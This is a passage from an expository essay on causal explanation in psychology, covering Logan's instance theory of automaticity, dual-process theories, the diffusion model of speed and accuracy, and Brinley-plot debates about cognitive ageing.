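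Hommel's third target is research on why people respond more slowly when one task follows closely on another. Hundreds of studies led researchers to conclude that the stage at which people select a response becomes overloaded. Hommel objects that this does not explain what happens at that stage or why it should overload more easily than others. He is right, but his charge that the explanation merely renames the effect seems too strong here. Researchers assign an effect to a stage by changing several factors and checking whether the influence of one depends on another. Their results show which changes affect performance and in what combination, which is causal information even if naming the stage adds nothing to it.

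### Testing whether a model produces the pattern

*Productive Explanation* (van Dongen, van Bork and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a theory explains a phenomenon. Researchers first turn the theory from words into a formal model and express the phenomenon as a statistical pattern. Then they simulate data from the model. The theory explains the phenomenon, at least to some degree, only if the pattern appears in those data.

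Their main example is the theory that self-control resembles a muscle that tires with use. It predicts that people who have just done a demanding task will give up sooner, or perform worse, on the next one. But it doesn't specify how demanding the first task must be, how long it must last or how quickly people recover. When researchers tested the effect in a large 2021 study, they had to ask the theorists what the theory predicted. Einstein's equations, by contrast, implied a definite amount by which the sun should bend starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

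The test is good at exposing theories that are too vague to imply anything, but it is less useful for deciding whether one feature affects another. Van Dongen and colleagues specify that by "production" they mean reproducing a pattern, not causing it. A model in which practice is the only link between speed and consistency can produce the same correlation as one in which speed directly makes the typist more consistent. To choose between these models, researchers would need a result that the models predict differently, such as what happens when a typist speeds up for some reason other than practice.

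### Explanation without a mechanism

The philosopher Michael Rescorla denies that psychology needs mechanisms to explain outcomes. On his account, as Siegel and Craver report it, psychologists explain an outcome by saying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed certain factors, including people's mental states. This account builds on James Woodward's work on causation. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward (2007) distinguishes theories on which a cause makes a difference to its effect from theories on which a causal process must connect the two. Rescorla's account is of the first kind.

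His main examples are Bayesian models of perception, in which the visual system estimates the scene by combining the light reaching the eye with prior expectations. People normally expect light to come from above, which affects whether they see a shaded patch as a bump or a hollow. If training changes the expectation, the same patch can look different. The model therefore helps explain what a person sees, without describing any neurons, by specifying what she would have seen with other expectations or other light.

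Rescorla compares such models with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver, who defend mechanistic explanation, reply that the law explains some things and not others. If someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law helps explain why it popped, because the temperature made a difference to the volume. But explaining why gases expand when heated requires describing how the molecules behave, because the law only restates the expansion in mathematical form.

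This distinction also weakens Cummins's second premise. If practice makes typists steadier, that can explain why a particular typist is steadier than she was last year. It does not explain why practice has that effect, and Cummins is right that a psychologist needs to know how typing works to explain that. But we can ask whether speed is causally relevant to consistency without asking how it has its effect, just as we can ask whether heat makes a balloon expand without asking what heat does to its molecules.

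### What would count as showing irrelevance

Hempel's account offers no real way to show that speed is irrelevant to consistency. Someone could also derive the typist's consistency from a law about practice, without mentioning speed. But whether a particular derivation includes speed or leaves it out does not show whether speed makes a difference.

Those who require a process model would accept that a typist's speed and consistency are causally unrelated if, in a well-supported model, the quantities that set her speed can change without altering her consistency. The evidence for this conclusion would be as strong as the evidence for the model.

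Interventionists count speed and consistency as causally unrelated only if no intervention on speed would change consistency or its probability. This standard is demanding because a factor can make no difference over one range and a large difference over another. Rescorla discusses a bridge that collapses under 8,356 kilograms when anything over 5,000 would have brought it down. Removing 1,000 kilograms would not have saved it, but removing 4,000 would have. An experimenter who tried only small reductions might conclude that weight was irrelevant, and one who asked typists to speed up only slightly could make the same mistake about speed.

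Siegel and Craver defend mechanistic explanation but accept the interventionist standard for causes. They argue that preventing low tide, while leaving everything else as it was, would not affect the next high tide, because low tide does not cause high tide. Mechanists like them therefore agree with interventionists on what it means for speed to be irrelevant to consistency, and their shared definition does not refer to a process model.

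It is harder to know that an intervention has changed only what it was meant to change. An experiment that trains people to change their expectation about the direction of light also gives them other beliefs, such as the belief that they have taken part in an experiment. Rescorla argues that the training still counts as an intervention on the expectation, because those beliefs could affect what people see only through the quantities in the Bayesian model, and the training changed just one of these. This argument is reasonable if the model is right, but it means that even in his own example, the case that the intervention changed only the expectation rests partly on a model of how people see.

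## Do the marks of automatic performance belong together?

An experienced driver can change gear in the middle of a conversation, and a fluent reader who glances at a word can hardly avoid reading it. Psychologists call such performance *automatic*. It is usually fast, takes little effort and is hard to stop, and the person is usually unaware of how she does it. These properties develop with practice, apparently together, so they raise the same question as a typist's speed and consistency.

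Researchers have never agreed on how many properties mark automatic performance. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, counted 3 on one well-known list, 5 on another and 12 on a third. Some researchers required an automatic process to have every property on their list, while others accepted a few. This disagreement mattered because researchers used the lists to test whether a process was automatic. To find out whether people recognise letters automatically, for example, a researcher would check for some of the properties. Anyone who then assumed that the other properties were present was relying on them all to occur together.

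The marks of automatic performance could be expected to occur together because most researchers thought of attention as a limited supply that mental processes draw on, and of an automatic process as one that needs none. Such a process would be fast and effortless because it never has to wait for attention. It would be hard to stop, because people control a process by giving it attention or withholding it, and unconscious, because people are aware only of what they attend to. On this view, every property results from the process no longer needing attention, so a process that has one of them should have them all.

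### Hard to stop but still effortful

In the early 1980s several researchers tested whether processes that are hard to stop are also effortless. To test whether a process is hard to stop, researchers usually use a task that John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. People are slower to name the colour of red ink when the ink spells BLUE, so they must be reading the word even though this hinders them. To measure effort, researchers add a second task or more material and see whether performance suffers.

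In *Automaticity and Learning*, Regan (1981) had participants learn the names of unfamiliar Armenian letters. Participants soon processed the letters whether they meant to or not, but doing so still took effort. Paap and Ogden (1981) came to the same conclusion about letters in general in *Letter encoding is an obligatory but capacity-demanding operation*.

Kahneman and Chajczyk (1983), in *Tests of the Automaticity of Reading*, had people name the colour of a bar while a word appeared nearby. The name of a different colour slowed them down, as in Stroop's test. But when the researchers added a second word unrelated to colour, the effect shrank by about half. If reading needed no attention, the extra word should have made no difference.

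Some researchers concluded that automaticity was not a coherent concept. Psychologists had, on this view, grouped together properties with no real connection.

### Logan's substitute test

Logan had replied to this conclusion in *Skill and Automaticity* (1985), arguing that each property changes with practice at its own rate, so a researcher who tests them all at one moment should expect some disagreement among them. Suppose that a new letter becomes impossible to ignore after 20 trials but takes 2,000 trials to become effortless. Researchers studying this same process would find neither property after 5 trials, only the first after 100, and both after 5,000.

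Logan also pointed out that "no current theory specifies how the different properties should be related". Without such a theory, nobody could say how much disagreement between the properties was too much. He proposed a more modest test, comparing performance before and after practice to see whether the properties all change in the same direction.

If an experimenter assigns people to practise a task, and they become faster, less dependent on effort and harder to distract, then practice affects all three properties. The properties therefore have a common cause, so they are not causally unrelated in the strong sense. We can draw this conclusion without an account of what practice does to people.

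But the test can't show whether one property affects another, or whether practice changes one process or several, and even the wear on a typist's keys would pass it.

It is also unclear what failing the test would mean. The theory that Logan published three years later predicts that practice will, in some circumstances, make a task faster but more vulnerable to interruption, as an ordinary consequence of its becoming automatic. A critic might say the same result showed that speed and effortlessness do not belong together.

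### A race between memories

The theory explains automatic performance by memory, without assuming a limited supply of attention. It has five steps:

1. A beginner uses a general method that works for any problem of the kind. A child, for example, adds 3 and 4 by counting.
2. Whenever someone attends to a problem, memory stores a separate record of that encounter, including the answer. Logan calls these records *instances*, or traces.
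3. When she attends to the same problem again, she begins to retrieve all the traces of it, whether or not she wants to.
4. The traces and the general method "race" each other, and she can respond as soon as the first of them supplies an answer.
5. As traces accumulate, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will be quick. Eventually the general method hardly ever wins.

Logan counts a response as automatic when it comes from memory. In the basic theory, practice changes only the number of memory traces, and neither the general method nor the retrieval of any one trace gets faster.

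The theory makes a precise prediction about how speed and consistency improve. Response times in many tasks follow a *power function* of practice, which has the form

mean time = a + bN<sup>−c</sup>,

where N is the number of times a person has met the problem, a is the fastest average she will ever reach, b is how much she can gain and c is how quickly she gains it. The theory implies that the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, will follow a curve of the same form. The values of a and b may differ between the two curves, but the exponent c must be the same.

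To see why, leave out the general method and suppose that the chance of one trace taking longer than t milliseconds is exp[−(t/s)²], where s is 903. Its average time is then 800 milliseconds. With n traces, the response takes longer than t only if every trace does. If the traces are independent, the chance of that is

(exp[−(t/s)²])<sup>n</sup> = exp[−n(t/s)²] = exp[−(t/(s/√n))²].

This is the original formula with s/√n in place of s. Four traces therefore halve every time in the distribution, and sixteen traces divide every time by four. If all the times halve, so must their average and their spread:

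| Traces | Mean (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Chance that one trace takes longer than this mean | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 418 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 400 | 209 | 82.2% | 45.6% |
| 16 | 200 | 105 | 95.2% | 45.6% |

The exponent here is 1/2 for both the mean and the standard deviation. If the square in the formula were replaced with another power, k, both exponents would be 1/k. Practice also brings smaller and smaller gains. In the table, the first three extra traces save 400 milliseconds and the next twelve save only 200, because a time that is already unusually short is hard to beat.

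Logan uses a theorem about the smallest values in large samples to extend the result to any distribution of positive times. This extension is a little too general. The lognormal distribution, for example, allows only positive times, but the fastest of many draws from it does not converge to this pattern.

Including the general method in the race also disturbs the result, because its times have a different distribution. Logan simulated races between a memory process and versions of the general method that differed in speed. Averaged over these versions, the general method still won 21% of the races on the sixteenth presentation and 16% on the thirty-second. Pairs of curves with a shared exponent nevertheless fitted the simulated times very closely.

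### Alphabet arithmetic

Logan tested the prediction on two very different tasks. In one, people decided as quickly as they could whether four letters spelled an English word. They became much faster on words and non-words they had seen before, but improved only slightly on new ones.

The other task was *alphabet arithmetic*, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. At first they count through the alphabet, which takes about 400 to 500 milliseconds per letter, plus about a second for everything else. Participants practised 80 problems, which combined ten letters with the addends 2, 3, 4 and 5 in both true and false equations. They saw each problem six times a session for twelve sessions. Average response times ranged from 4,285 milliseconds down to 816, and standard deviations from 1,408 down to 162.

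Logan fitted curves to the means and standard deviations in two ways, first with one exponent for both and then with an exponent for each. These are his results for the true equations, with the typical size of the gap between the curves and the data:

| Number added | Shared exponent | Typical gap (ms) | Separate exponents (mean; standard deviation) | Typical gap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.317 | 59 | 0.251; 0.383 | 55 |
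| 3 | 0.255 | 82 | 0.228; 0.332 | 81 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 149 | 0.241; 0.303 | 149 |
| 5 | 0.327 | 206 | 0.328; 0.321 | 206 |

The curves with a shared exponent fit almost as well as those with separate exponents, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the fit hardly depends on the exponents. In the first word experiment, the best separate exponents for non-words were 0.327 for the mean and 0.970 for the standard deviation, yet forcing them to be equal increased the typical gap between curve and data only from 10.9 to 12.2 milliseconds. The data are consistent with equal exponents, but the fit might have been about as good if the true exponents were unequal. Logan also acknowledged that rival theories had made no prediction about the standard deviation, so the result did not count against them.

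The curves fitted worst when people had to add 5. After about 24 presentations of these problems, participants suddenly began to improve faster. Several said they had decided to memorise these equations because they were the hardest. When Logan fitted one pair of curves to the first 24 presentations and another to the rest, the typical gap between the curves and the data for true equations fell from 206 milliseconds to 90. Fitting the two periods separately is reasonable, but it means that the simple version of the theory, in which only the number of traces changes, was wrong about these problems.

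A thirteenth session, which used letters from the other half of the alphabet, gave more direct evidence that participants had switched to memory. By the end of training, they took hardly any longer to add 5 than to add 2. With the new letters, each extra step again added about 400 milliseconds. If practice had made them better at counting, they should have been quick with the new letters too.

A last experiment tested whether people keep a separate trace of each encounter. Some participants always judged whether a string of letters was a word, and others alternated between judging that and judging whether they could pronounce it. Those who alternated gained less speed on the word question, but were just as good at estimating how often they had seen each string. So the encounters had left traces even when they added little speed. Logan notes that this counts against theories in which practice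 only strengthens a single link between a stimulus and a response and conflicting responses cancel out. A theory with both links and separate traces could still explain it.

### What the theory ties together

In this theory, neither speed nor consistency affects the other. The mean and the standard deviation are two summaries of the same set of possible times, and the number of traces determines both. If a stiffer key added 50 milliseconds to every response, the mean would rise by that amount and the standard deviation would stay the same. Speed and consistency are therefore causally unrelated in the weaker sense but not in the stronger one. Logan's earlier test could have shown that practice affects both, but the theory also explains how and predicts how much each should change.

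Logan's theory connects most of the other properties of automatic performance much more loosely. Effort is one example. Someone who is counting through the alphabet will struggle if she also has to count backwards aloud. Once she remembers the answers, the second task disrupts her less because she is no longer counting. This need not mean that remembering takes fewer mental resources. Logan suggests that practice seems to reduce interference partly because experimenters choose second tasks that interfere with the beginner's method. A second task that interfered with memory but not with counting might disrupt an expert more than a beginner.

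Whether this happens depends on the methods people start and end with, a prediction that follows from Newell's point about methods. The same is true of the time that each extra letter adds in alphabet arithmetic. This extra time disappears because memory retrieval has no counting steps, so a task that never involved counting would have no such time to lose. Judging whether letters spell a word, for example, is fast and fairly effortless from the start.

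Lack of awareness probably has a similar explanation. Counting has steps that a person can notice, whereas an answer from memory arrives all at once. People also remember little of what they do automatically, such as pulling away from a traffic light. According to Logan, this is because a single trace is harder to pick out among thousands like it, even though those traces together make the response faster. He compares this to a dense forest, where the density makes the forest easier to find but any particular tree harder to find.

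The remaining property on the usual lists, being hard to stop, follows from the assumption that attending to something is enough to start retrieving whatever one associates with it, rather than from the race. Logan adds that a process can start unintentionally and still be under control. Skilled typists can often stop within a keystroke of a stop signal, and the Stroop effect can disappear when people treat the word as a string of letters to search through.

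So a person's performance could be automatic by Logan's definition without having every property on anyone's list, and it could have several of the properties without being automatic. Two tasks may differ in effort just because one has an easier general method. Logan therefore thinks the properties are a better guide to automaticity when researchers compare the same task at different stages of practice than when they compare different tasks.

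### The shape of individual learning

The power function was one of the main attractions of the theory, since researchers had found it in tasks from rolling cigars to proving theorems in geometry. In *The Power Law Repealed*, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued that the power function was largely a product of averaging. They fitted power functions and exponential functions to 7,910 series of response times from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential function fitted better in every unaveraged data set.

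On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same proportion of what the learner still has to gain. On a power curve, that proportion gets smaller as she practises. Suppose that two people each start 1,000 milliseconds above their best possible time. One closes half the remaining gap on every trial and the other closes a tenth:

| | Start | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
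| Fast learner's gap (ms) | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 |
| Slow learner's gap (ms) | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 729 | 656 |
| Average gap (ms) | 1,000 | 700 | 530 | 427 | 359 |
| Fall in the average | | 30% | 24% | 19% | 16% |

Both learners improve by a constant proportion, but their average improves by a shrinking proportion, as it would on a power curve. The fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain, so later improvement in the average comes mostly from the slow one. Logan fitted his curves to averages, so their good fit is weak evidence about how any one participant learned.

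This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which a person stores every encounter and retrieves all the traces independently. It is much less of a problem for the connection between speed and consistency. In the derivation, the mean and standard deviation shrink together because practice rescales the whole distribution of times, and they would also shrink together if the rescaling were exponential. Finding that they shrink together would not show that memories race each other, because any theory with this kind of rescaling predicts it. So it could still be true that neither speed nor consistency affects the other, even if Logan was wrong about the process.

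### Examining the features separately

Because the features do not always occur together, other psychologists gave up the idea that they form a unit. Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer (2006) argued that researchers should define each feature of automaticity without reference to the others and investigate it separately. *Automaticity* (Moors, 2016) gives such definitions. For example, a process is efficient if it needs little attention and fast if it takes little time. It is uncontrolled if the person has no goal concerning it, if what she wants does not happen, or if what she wants happens but not because of her goal. None of these definitions implies another, so researchers have to discover whether the features are connected.

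She then reviews evidence on whether goals, attention and consciousness require one another. Dependence is easier to disprove than to prove. Researchers would have to check every case to show that people need attention to be conscious of something, but a single case of consciousness without attention would refute the claim.

Moors finds that none of the three is both necessary and sufficient for another. For instance, pictures that people could not consciously see have still drawn their attention, so attention is not enough for consciousness. Such findings do not require a theory of how attention works. But critics of some studies of consciousness without attention have objected that participants were still attending a little, and that objection is hard to answer without some account of what attention is and how people direct it.

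Moors proposes a model to explain why the features often fail to occur together. She suggests that a process needs a good enough mental representation of whatever it works on, and that several factors add to the quality of that representation, including how long a stimulus lasts, how intense it is, how often the person has met it and how much attention it gets. In her model, conscious processing requires a higher-quality representation than unconscious processing, and more of one factor can make up for less of another. For example, she cites a finding by Reynolds and colleagues that unattended stimuli need 50% more contrast than attended ones.

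If she is right, some marks of automaticity may even tend to exclude each other. Among stimuli that people only just manage to process, the brief ones will usually have received more attention, since otherwise people would not have processed them at all. The typing agency's slow typists were all accurate for the same reason. A researcher who studied only such stimuli would find that rapid processing went with more attention, the opposite of what the traditional lists suggest.

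### Two types of thinking

A similar dispute concerns reasoning. According to *dual-process* theories, people have one kind of thinking that is fast, effortless and intuitive, and another that is slow, effortful and deliberate. Psychologists usually call them Type 1 and Type 2, or System 1 and System 2. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* describes the popularity of these theories in economics, philosophy and related fields as hard to overestimate.

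Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, challenged the assumption that the features come in two bundles. They focused on whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient. If a process can have or lack each of these features, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the two types cover only two of them. They argued that nobody had shown these two to be especially common. They wrote that, for all anyone knows, unconscious processes are no more likely to be unintentional than intentional (quoted in Nadurak, 2021, *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts*).

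One of their examples is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, although the answer is 5. The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains why this response fits neither type. People can't control which answer occurs to them first, and no experiment has managed to change it. Yet the process is intentional, because reading the question brings 10 cents to mind only if they are trying to solve it.

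Pennycook, De Neys and three colleagues (2018), all supporters of dual-process theories, replied in the same year in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. They distinguished the feature that defines the two types from features that usually accompany it. They argued that a theory needs only one defining feature, so it can survive the discovery that the others do not occur together. Two of the five, Evans and Stanovich (2013), had already taken this position. They defined Type 1 processes as autonomous, meaning that they run whenever the right trigger appears and do not need controlled attention. They defined Type 2 processes by their use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they work on it, and by the ability to reason about suppositions without confusing them with beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak (2012), in *Defining features versus incidental correlates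 of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, had complained that critics mistook long lists of descriptions for a theory that the properties must occur together.

Melnikoff and Bargh replied that the theory makes no predictions if its defining feature need not correlate with speed, effort, awareness or anything else. They also pointed out that their opponents still described Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding.

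Pennycook and colleagues are right that a missing correlation can't refute a definition. Logan's theory likewise defines automatic performance by memory retrieval and treats effortlessness as something that often comes with it. But with a few further assumptions, Logan could also derive from his definition how speed and consistency should change. Dual-process theorists can derive much less from theirs. They can predict that if Type 2 thinking depends on working memory, giving people a string of digits to remember should impair it and leave Type 1 thinking mostly alone. Melnikoff and Bargh therefore go too far, but they are partly right, because this prediction concerns only effort and by itself implies nothing about which kind of thinking is conscious or which gives better answers.

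The prediction also becomes less clear if the use of working memory is a matter of degree, as some critics Nadurak discusses believe. Nadurak proposes to classify the individual steps of an inference, rather than the whole inference, by whether the person consciously controls them. For example, a doctor might know at once that a certain class of drugs has side effects, then work out deliberately that a new drug belongs to that class. Each step is either automatic or controlled, although the inference as a whole is a mix of both.

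Judging each step separately would remove some of the mixed cases, perhaps including the bat-and-ball puzzle, where deciding to solve it is one step and having "10 cents" come to mind is another. But a psychologist would first have to identify the steps. Whether the features of a piece of reasoning occur together would then depend on how she divides it, and she could not divide it correctly without at least a rough model of the process.

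The two disputes also concern correlations across different sets of cases. Logan compared one task at different stages of practice, where the properties tend to change together. The claim about two types of thinking is that the properties go together across all mental processes. A psychologist testing that claim would have to decide which processes to sample. She could find a strong correlation by choosing mostly reflexes and long division, or a weak one by choosing mostly puzzles like the bat and the ball.

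## How a model of decisions separates speed from accuracy

Logan's theory deals with response times and hardly at all with errors. But in most tasks people can answer sooner if they accept more errors, so a fast performer may be skilled or hasty. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary men who press a button to show whether a string of letters is a word. The 22-year-old is much quicker, but the 73-year-old gets slightly more right. The older man could be slower because he is worse at recognising words, more careful, or slower to press buttons.

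### Evidence and caution

The model that psychologists use most for such tasks is the *diffusion model*, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It applies to quick choices between two answers and works as follows:

1. A running total of evidence starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer. If the person favours one answer in advance, the total starts nearer to that boundary.
2. Evidence from the stimulus moves the total towards the correct boundary at an average rate v. The evidence is noisy, so the total wanders on the way.
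3. The person decides when the total reaches either boundary. If noise has carried it to the wrong one, she makes an error.
4. Seeing the stimulus and moving the finger take some further time, called *non-decision time*.

The rate is higher when the stimulus is easy or the person is good at the task. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because a careful person waits for more evidence. If the total starts midway and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second, then

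accuracy = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−va</sup>)

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as va grows. These are the results for four people, with times in seconds:

| | Rate (v) | Boundary distance (a) | Correct | Mean decision time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Beth | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
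| Carol | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Dora | 2 | 1.14 | 91% | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Beth takes in evidence twice as fast as Ann, which makes her quicker and more accurate. Carol sets her boundaries twice as far apart as Ann does, and she is exactly as accurate as Beth but takes four times as long. So faster people will be more accurate if people differ mainly in rate, but less accurate if they differ mainly in caution. Dora has Beth's rate but is slightly more cautious than Beth. She takes as long as Ann and makes about a third as many errors. In a group of Anns and Doras, speed and accuracy would be almost uncorrelated, even though rate and caution each affect both.

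The correlation between speed and accuracy therefore doesn't show which quantity varies. Measuring consistency wouldn't help much either, because a higher rate and closer boundaries both make decision times shorter and less variable. By contrast, extra non-decision time, like a stiffer key, makes responses slower on average but no more variable, and it doesn't affect accuracy.

In the model, the rate and the boundaries determine both when the total reaches a boundary and which one it reaches. People who hurry move their boundaries closer together, which makes them both faster and less accurate. A lighter button would make them faster without making them less accurate. Time would affect accuracy if an experimenter cut people off at a fixed moment, as with the adding machine, because they would have gathered less evidence. But the cutoff would then replace their own rule for when to stop. When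 people decide for themselves when to answer, differences in their speed don't cause the differences in their accuracy.

### Working back from the data

Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse, from a person's responses to the quantities that produced them. Suppose the older man in the example averages 0.75 seconds and gets 90% right. At least two explanations fit:

| | Rate | Boundary distance | Non-decision time | Mean response time | Correct | Standard deviation |
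|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger man | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 88% | 0.15 |
| Older man, first explanation | 1.58 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.27 |
| Older man, second explanation | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.15 |

On the first explanation, he takes in evidence more slowly than the younger man and is more cautious. On the second, he decides almost exactly as the younger man does, and nearly all the delay comes from his eyes and hands. We can't tell the two apart from his mean response time and accuracy, but we can from the spread of his response times, provided his non-decision time is roughly constant.

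A simplified method called EZ-diffusion uses just these three statistics. Van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2017), in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, recommend it for detecting simple differences between conditions. Ratcliff's full model also uses the shape of the distribution and the speed of errors, and allows the rate and the starting point to vary from trial to trial.

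### Correlations between reaction times

The same difficulty arises when researchers correlate people's times on different tasks. In 2013 the psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich worked out what can be inferred from such correlations if a response consists of three stages: perceiving, a central step such as choosing, and moving. In their model, people differ in general speed, which affects every stage. They also differ in how quickly they carry out the central step of each task and in the remaining time they take to perceive and move. Even the correlation between average times on two tasks then depends on at least ten quantities.

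For example, suppose that differences in general speed make people's times vary with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds on each of two tasks. The tasks have unrelated central steps, each of which adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. The times on the two tasks will still correlate at 60² / (60² + 30²) = 0.8, so a high correlation doesn't show that the tasks share a central step.

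Researchers often subtract one condition from another to try to remove differences in general speed. In Stroop's colour-naming task, conflicting words slow people down, and matching words, such as RED in red ink, speed them up compared with a row of neutral symbols. If automatic reading causes both effects, one might expect people who speed up more with matching words to slow down more with conflicting ones. Some psychologists have taken weak correlations between the two effects as evidence of two mechanisms.

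Miller and Ulrich showed that this doesn't follow, and invented figures make it clear why. Suppose one mechanism gives each person a benefit and a cost of the same size, which varies among people with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. With 25 trials per condition, each person's average might be off by about 30 milliseconds. The neutral average enters both differences, but with opposite signs. If it happens to be too high, the benefit looks too large and the cost too small. The correlation is then

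(20² − 30²) / (20² + 30² + 30²) = −0.23,

so benefit and cost appear to be opposed although the same mechanism produces both. With 225 trials per condition, the error would fall to 10 milliseconds and the correlation would be 0.5.

Miller and Ulrich's warning applies to a well-known 2002 study of attention, which measured alerting, orienting to a location and resolving conflict. The three measures hardly correlated with one another, and the researchers concluded that they depended on separate processes. But each measure was a difference between conditions, some with only about 25 trials per person, and Miller and Ulrich found that correlations between such measures can be low even when the processes overlap. The low correlations therefore give little support to the conclusion, though it may be right.

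### One general slowing?

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns ageing. Researchers plot older adults' average response time in each condition of an experiment against younger adults' average. The points in such a graph, called a *Brinley plot*, nearly always fall close to a straight line, usually with a slope of about 1.5 and a negative intercept. Many psychologists inferred that ageing slows every mental step by about the same factor, so its effects could be explained without a separate model of each task.

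The line does fit that idea. Suppose ageing makes every decision take 50% longer but doesn't change the 300 milliseconds spent seeing and moving. A response that takes younger adults 500 milliseconds will take older adults 300 + 1.5 × 200 = 600, and one that takes 900 will take 1,200. Both points lie on a line with a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −150.

Ratcliff, Spieler and McKoon (2000) argued in *Explicitly modeling the effects of aging on response time* that the slope measures the relative spread of the two groups' times, not their relative speed. When two sets of times have distributions of the same shape, plotting one against the other in order of size gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of their standard deviations. If the younger adults' times average 600 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, and the older adults' average 700 with a standard deviation of 150,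 the slope is 1.5. It would still be 1.5 if the older adults averaged 500 and were the faster group.

Myerson, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of group differences in processing speed*, replied that a Brinley plot pairs the two groups' times for each condition rather than putting the times in order of size. The points would therefore have scattered if the conditions that were hard for the young had been easy for the old. They also pointed out that the slope of any regression line depends on the ratio of the standard deviations. Both points are correct. If every time becomes 1.5 times as long, the standard deviation also becomes 1.5 times as large, so a slope of 1.5 may reflect slowing.

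A 1998 experiment by Ratcliff and Jeffrey Rouder is harder to answer. Young people judged whether squares of black, white and grey pixels were bright or dark. When told to be fast, they averaged about 350 milliseconds, and hard squares took them less than 50 milliseconds longer than easy ones. When told to be accurate, they averaged about 700 milliseconds, and the difference grew to about 200. Plotting the careful times against the fast ones gives a line with a slope of 2.82 and an intercept of −282 milliseconds, much like the line from plotting old people's times against young people's. But the same people produced both sets of times, so the line can't show that anyone's mental processes had slowed with age. Accuracy changed by at most about five percentage points between the two conditions, so two age groups with similar error rates could still differ a good deal in caution.

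Ratcliff and colleagues then simulated groups of 200 younger and 200 older people with the diffusion model, changing one quantity at a time. These are two of their results, with rates and distances converted to the units used above:

| What differs | Younger group | Older group | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate only | 3 to 7 | 1 to 5 | 1.62 | −191 ms |
| Boundary distance only | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 1.53 | −85 ms |

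The first older group takes in evidence more slowly, and the second is just more careful, but their Brinley plots look alike. Further simulations varied rate, caution and non-decision time together and also gave ordinary lines. The simulations contained no new data from older people, so they couldn't show which quantity ageing changes, but they did show that a Brinley plot can't identify it. Nicosia, Cohen-Shikora and Strube (2022) reached a similar conclusion about studies of attentional control in *What Can Brinley Plots Tell Us About Cognitive Aging?*, after testing the method on eight simulated data sets.

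Straight lines also appear without any difference in age. Hale and Jansen (1994), in *Global Processing-Time Coefficients Characterize Individual and Group Differences in Cognitive Speed*, gave 40 people seven tasks, from letter classification to mental paper-folding. The times of the fastest and slowest quarters were almost perfect linear functions of the whole group's times. Ratcliff and colleagues also reproduced this pattern, but they gave each simulated person the same basic rate, caution and non-decision time in all sixteen conditions. This assumes that differences between people are consistent across conditions. Whether that holds for real people across seven different tasks is a large part of what a theory of general speed tries to explain.

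### What the model finds in older adults

To learn which quantities change with age, researchers have to fit the model to people's times and errors together. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, combined studies that had done this, with 1,503 participants in all. The younger groups averaged 21 years of age and the older groups 70. These are the average differences, in standard deviations:

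| Quantity | Older adults compared with younger |
|---|---|
| Non-decision time | 1.67 longer |
| Boundary distance | 0.73 wider |
| Rate in perceptual tasks | 0.61 lower |
| Rate in memory tasks | 0.33 lower |
| Rate in telling words from non-words | 0.62 higher |

Older adults were more cautious and needed more time for seeing and moving, whatever the task. They took in evidence more slowly in some tasks and faster in others, which is hard to reconcile with a single factor that slows everything. These results are less reliable than they look, partly because Theisen and colleagues found signs of publication bias for all three quantities. Only 16 of the 135 estimates of how fast people took in evidence came from word tasks, and about half the samples came from papers that Ratcliff had co-written. The differences are also measured relative to how much people vary, so they don't show how many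 milliseconds each quantity contributes.

The result for words is also compatible with general slowing. Older adults have had longer to learn words, and a larger vocabulary may supply stronger evidence, which could outweigh a real loss of speed. Dirk, Kratzsch and colleagues (2017), in *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, found some support for the link between vocabulary and evidence. They gave a word task on paper and timed each answer with a digital pen. Older adults were more cautious and had a non-decision time 53 milliseconds longer than younger adults, but their rates were the same. Across the whole sample, people who scored higher on a vocabulary test had higher rates.

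Myerson and colleagues, who defend general slowing, argue that combined results from visual search, mental rotation and memory scanning support their reading of the slope, and that earlier studies had tested the caution hypothesis extensively and found it inadequate. *The difference engine*, by Myerson, Hale and colleagues, describes thinking as a series of generic steps, all of which some people tend to carry out quickly and others slowly. Both sides therefore now have a process model that fits the straight lines.

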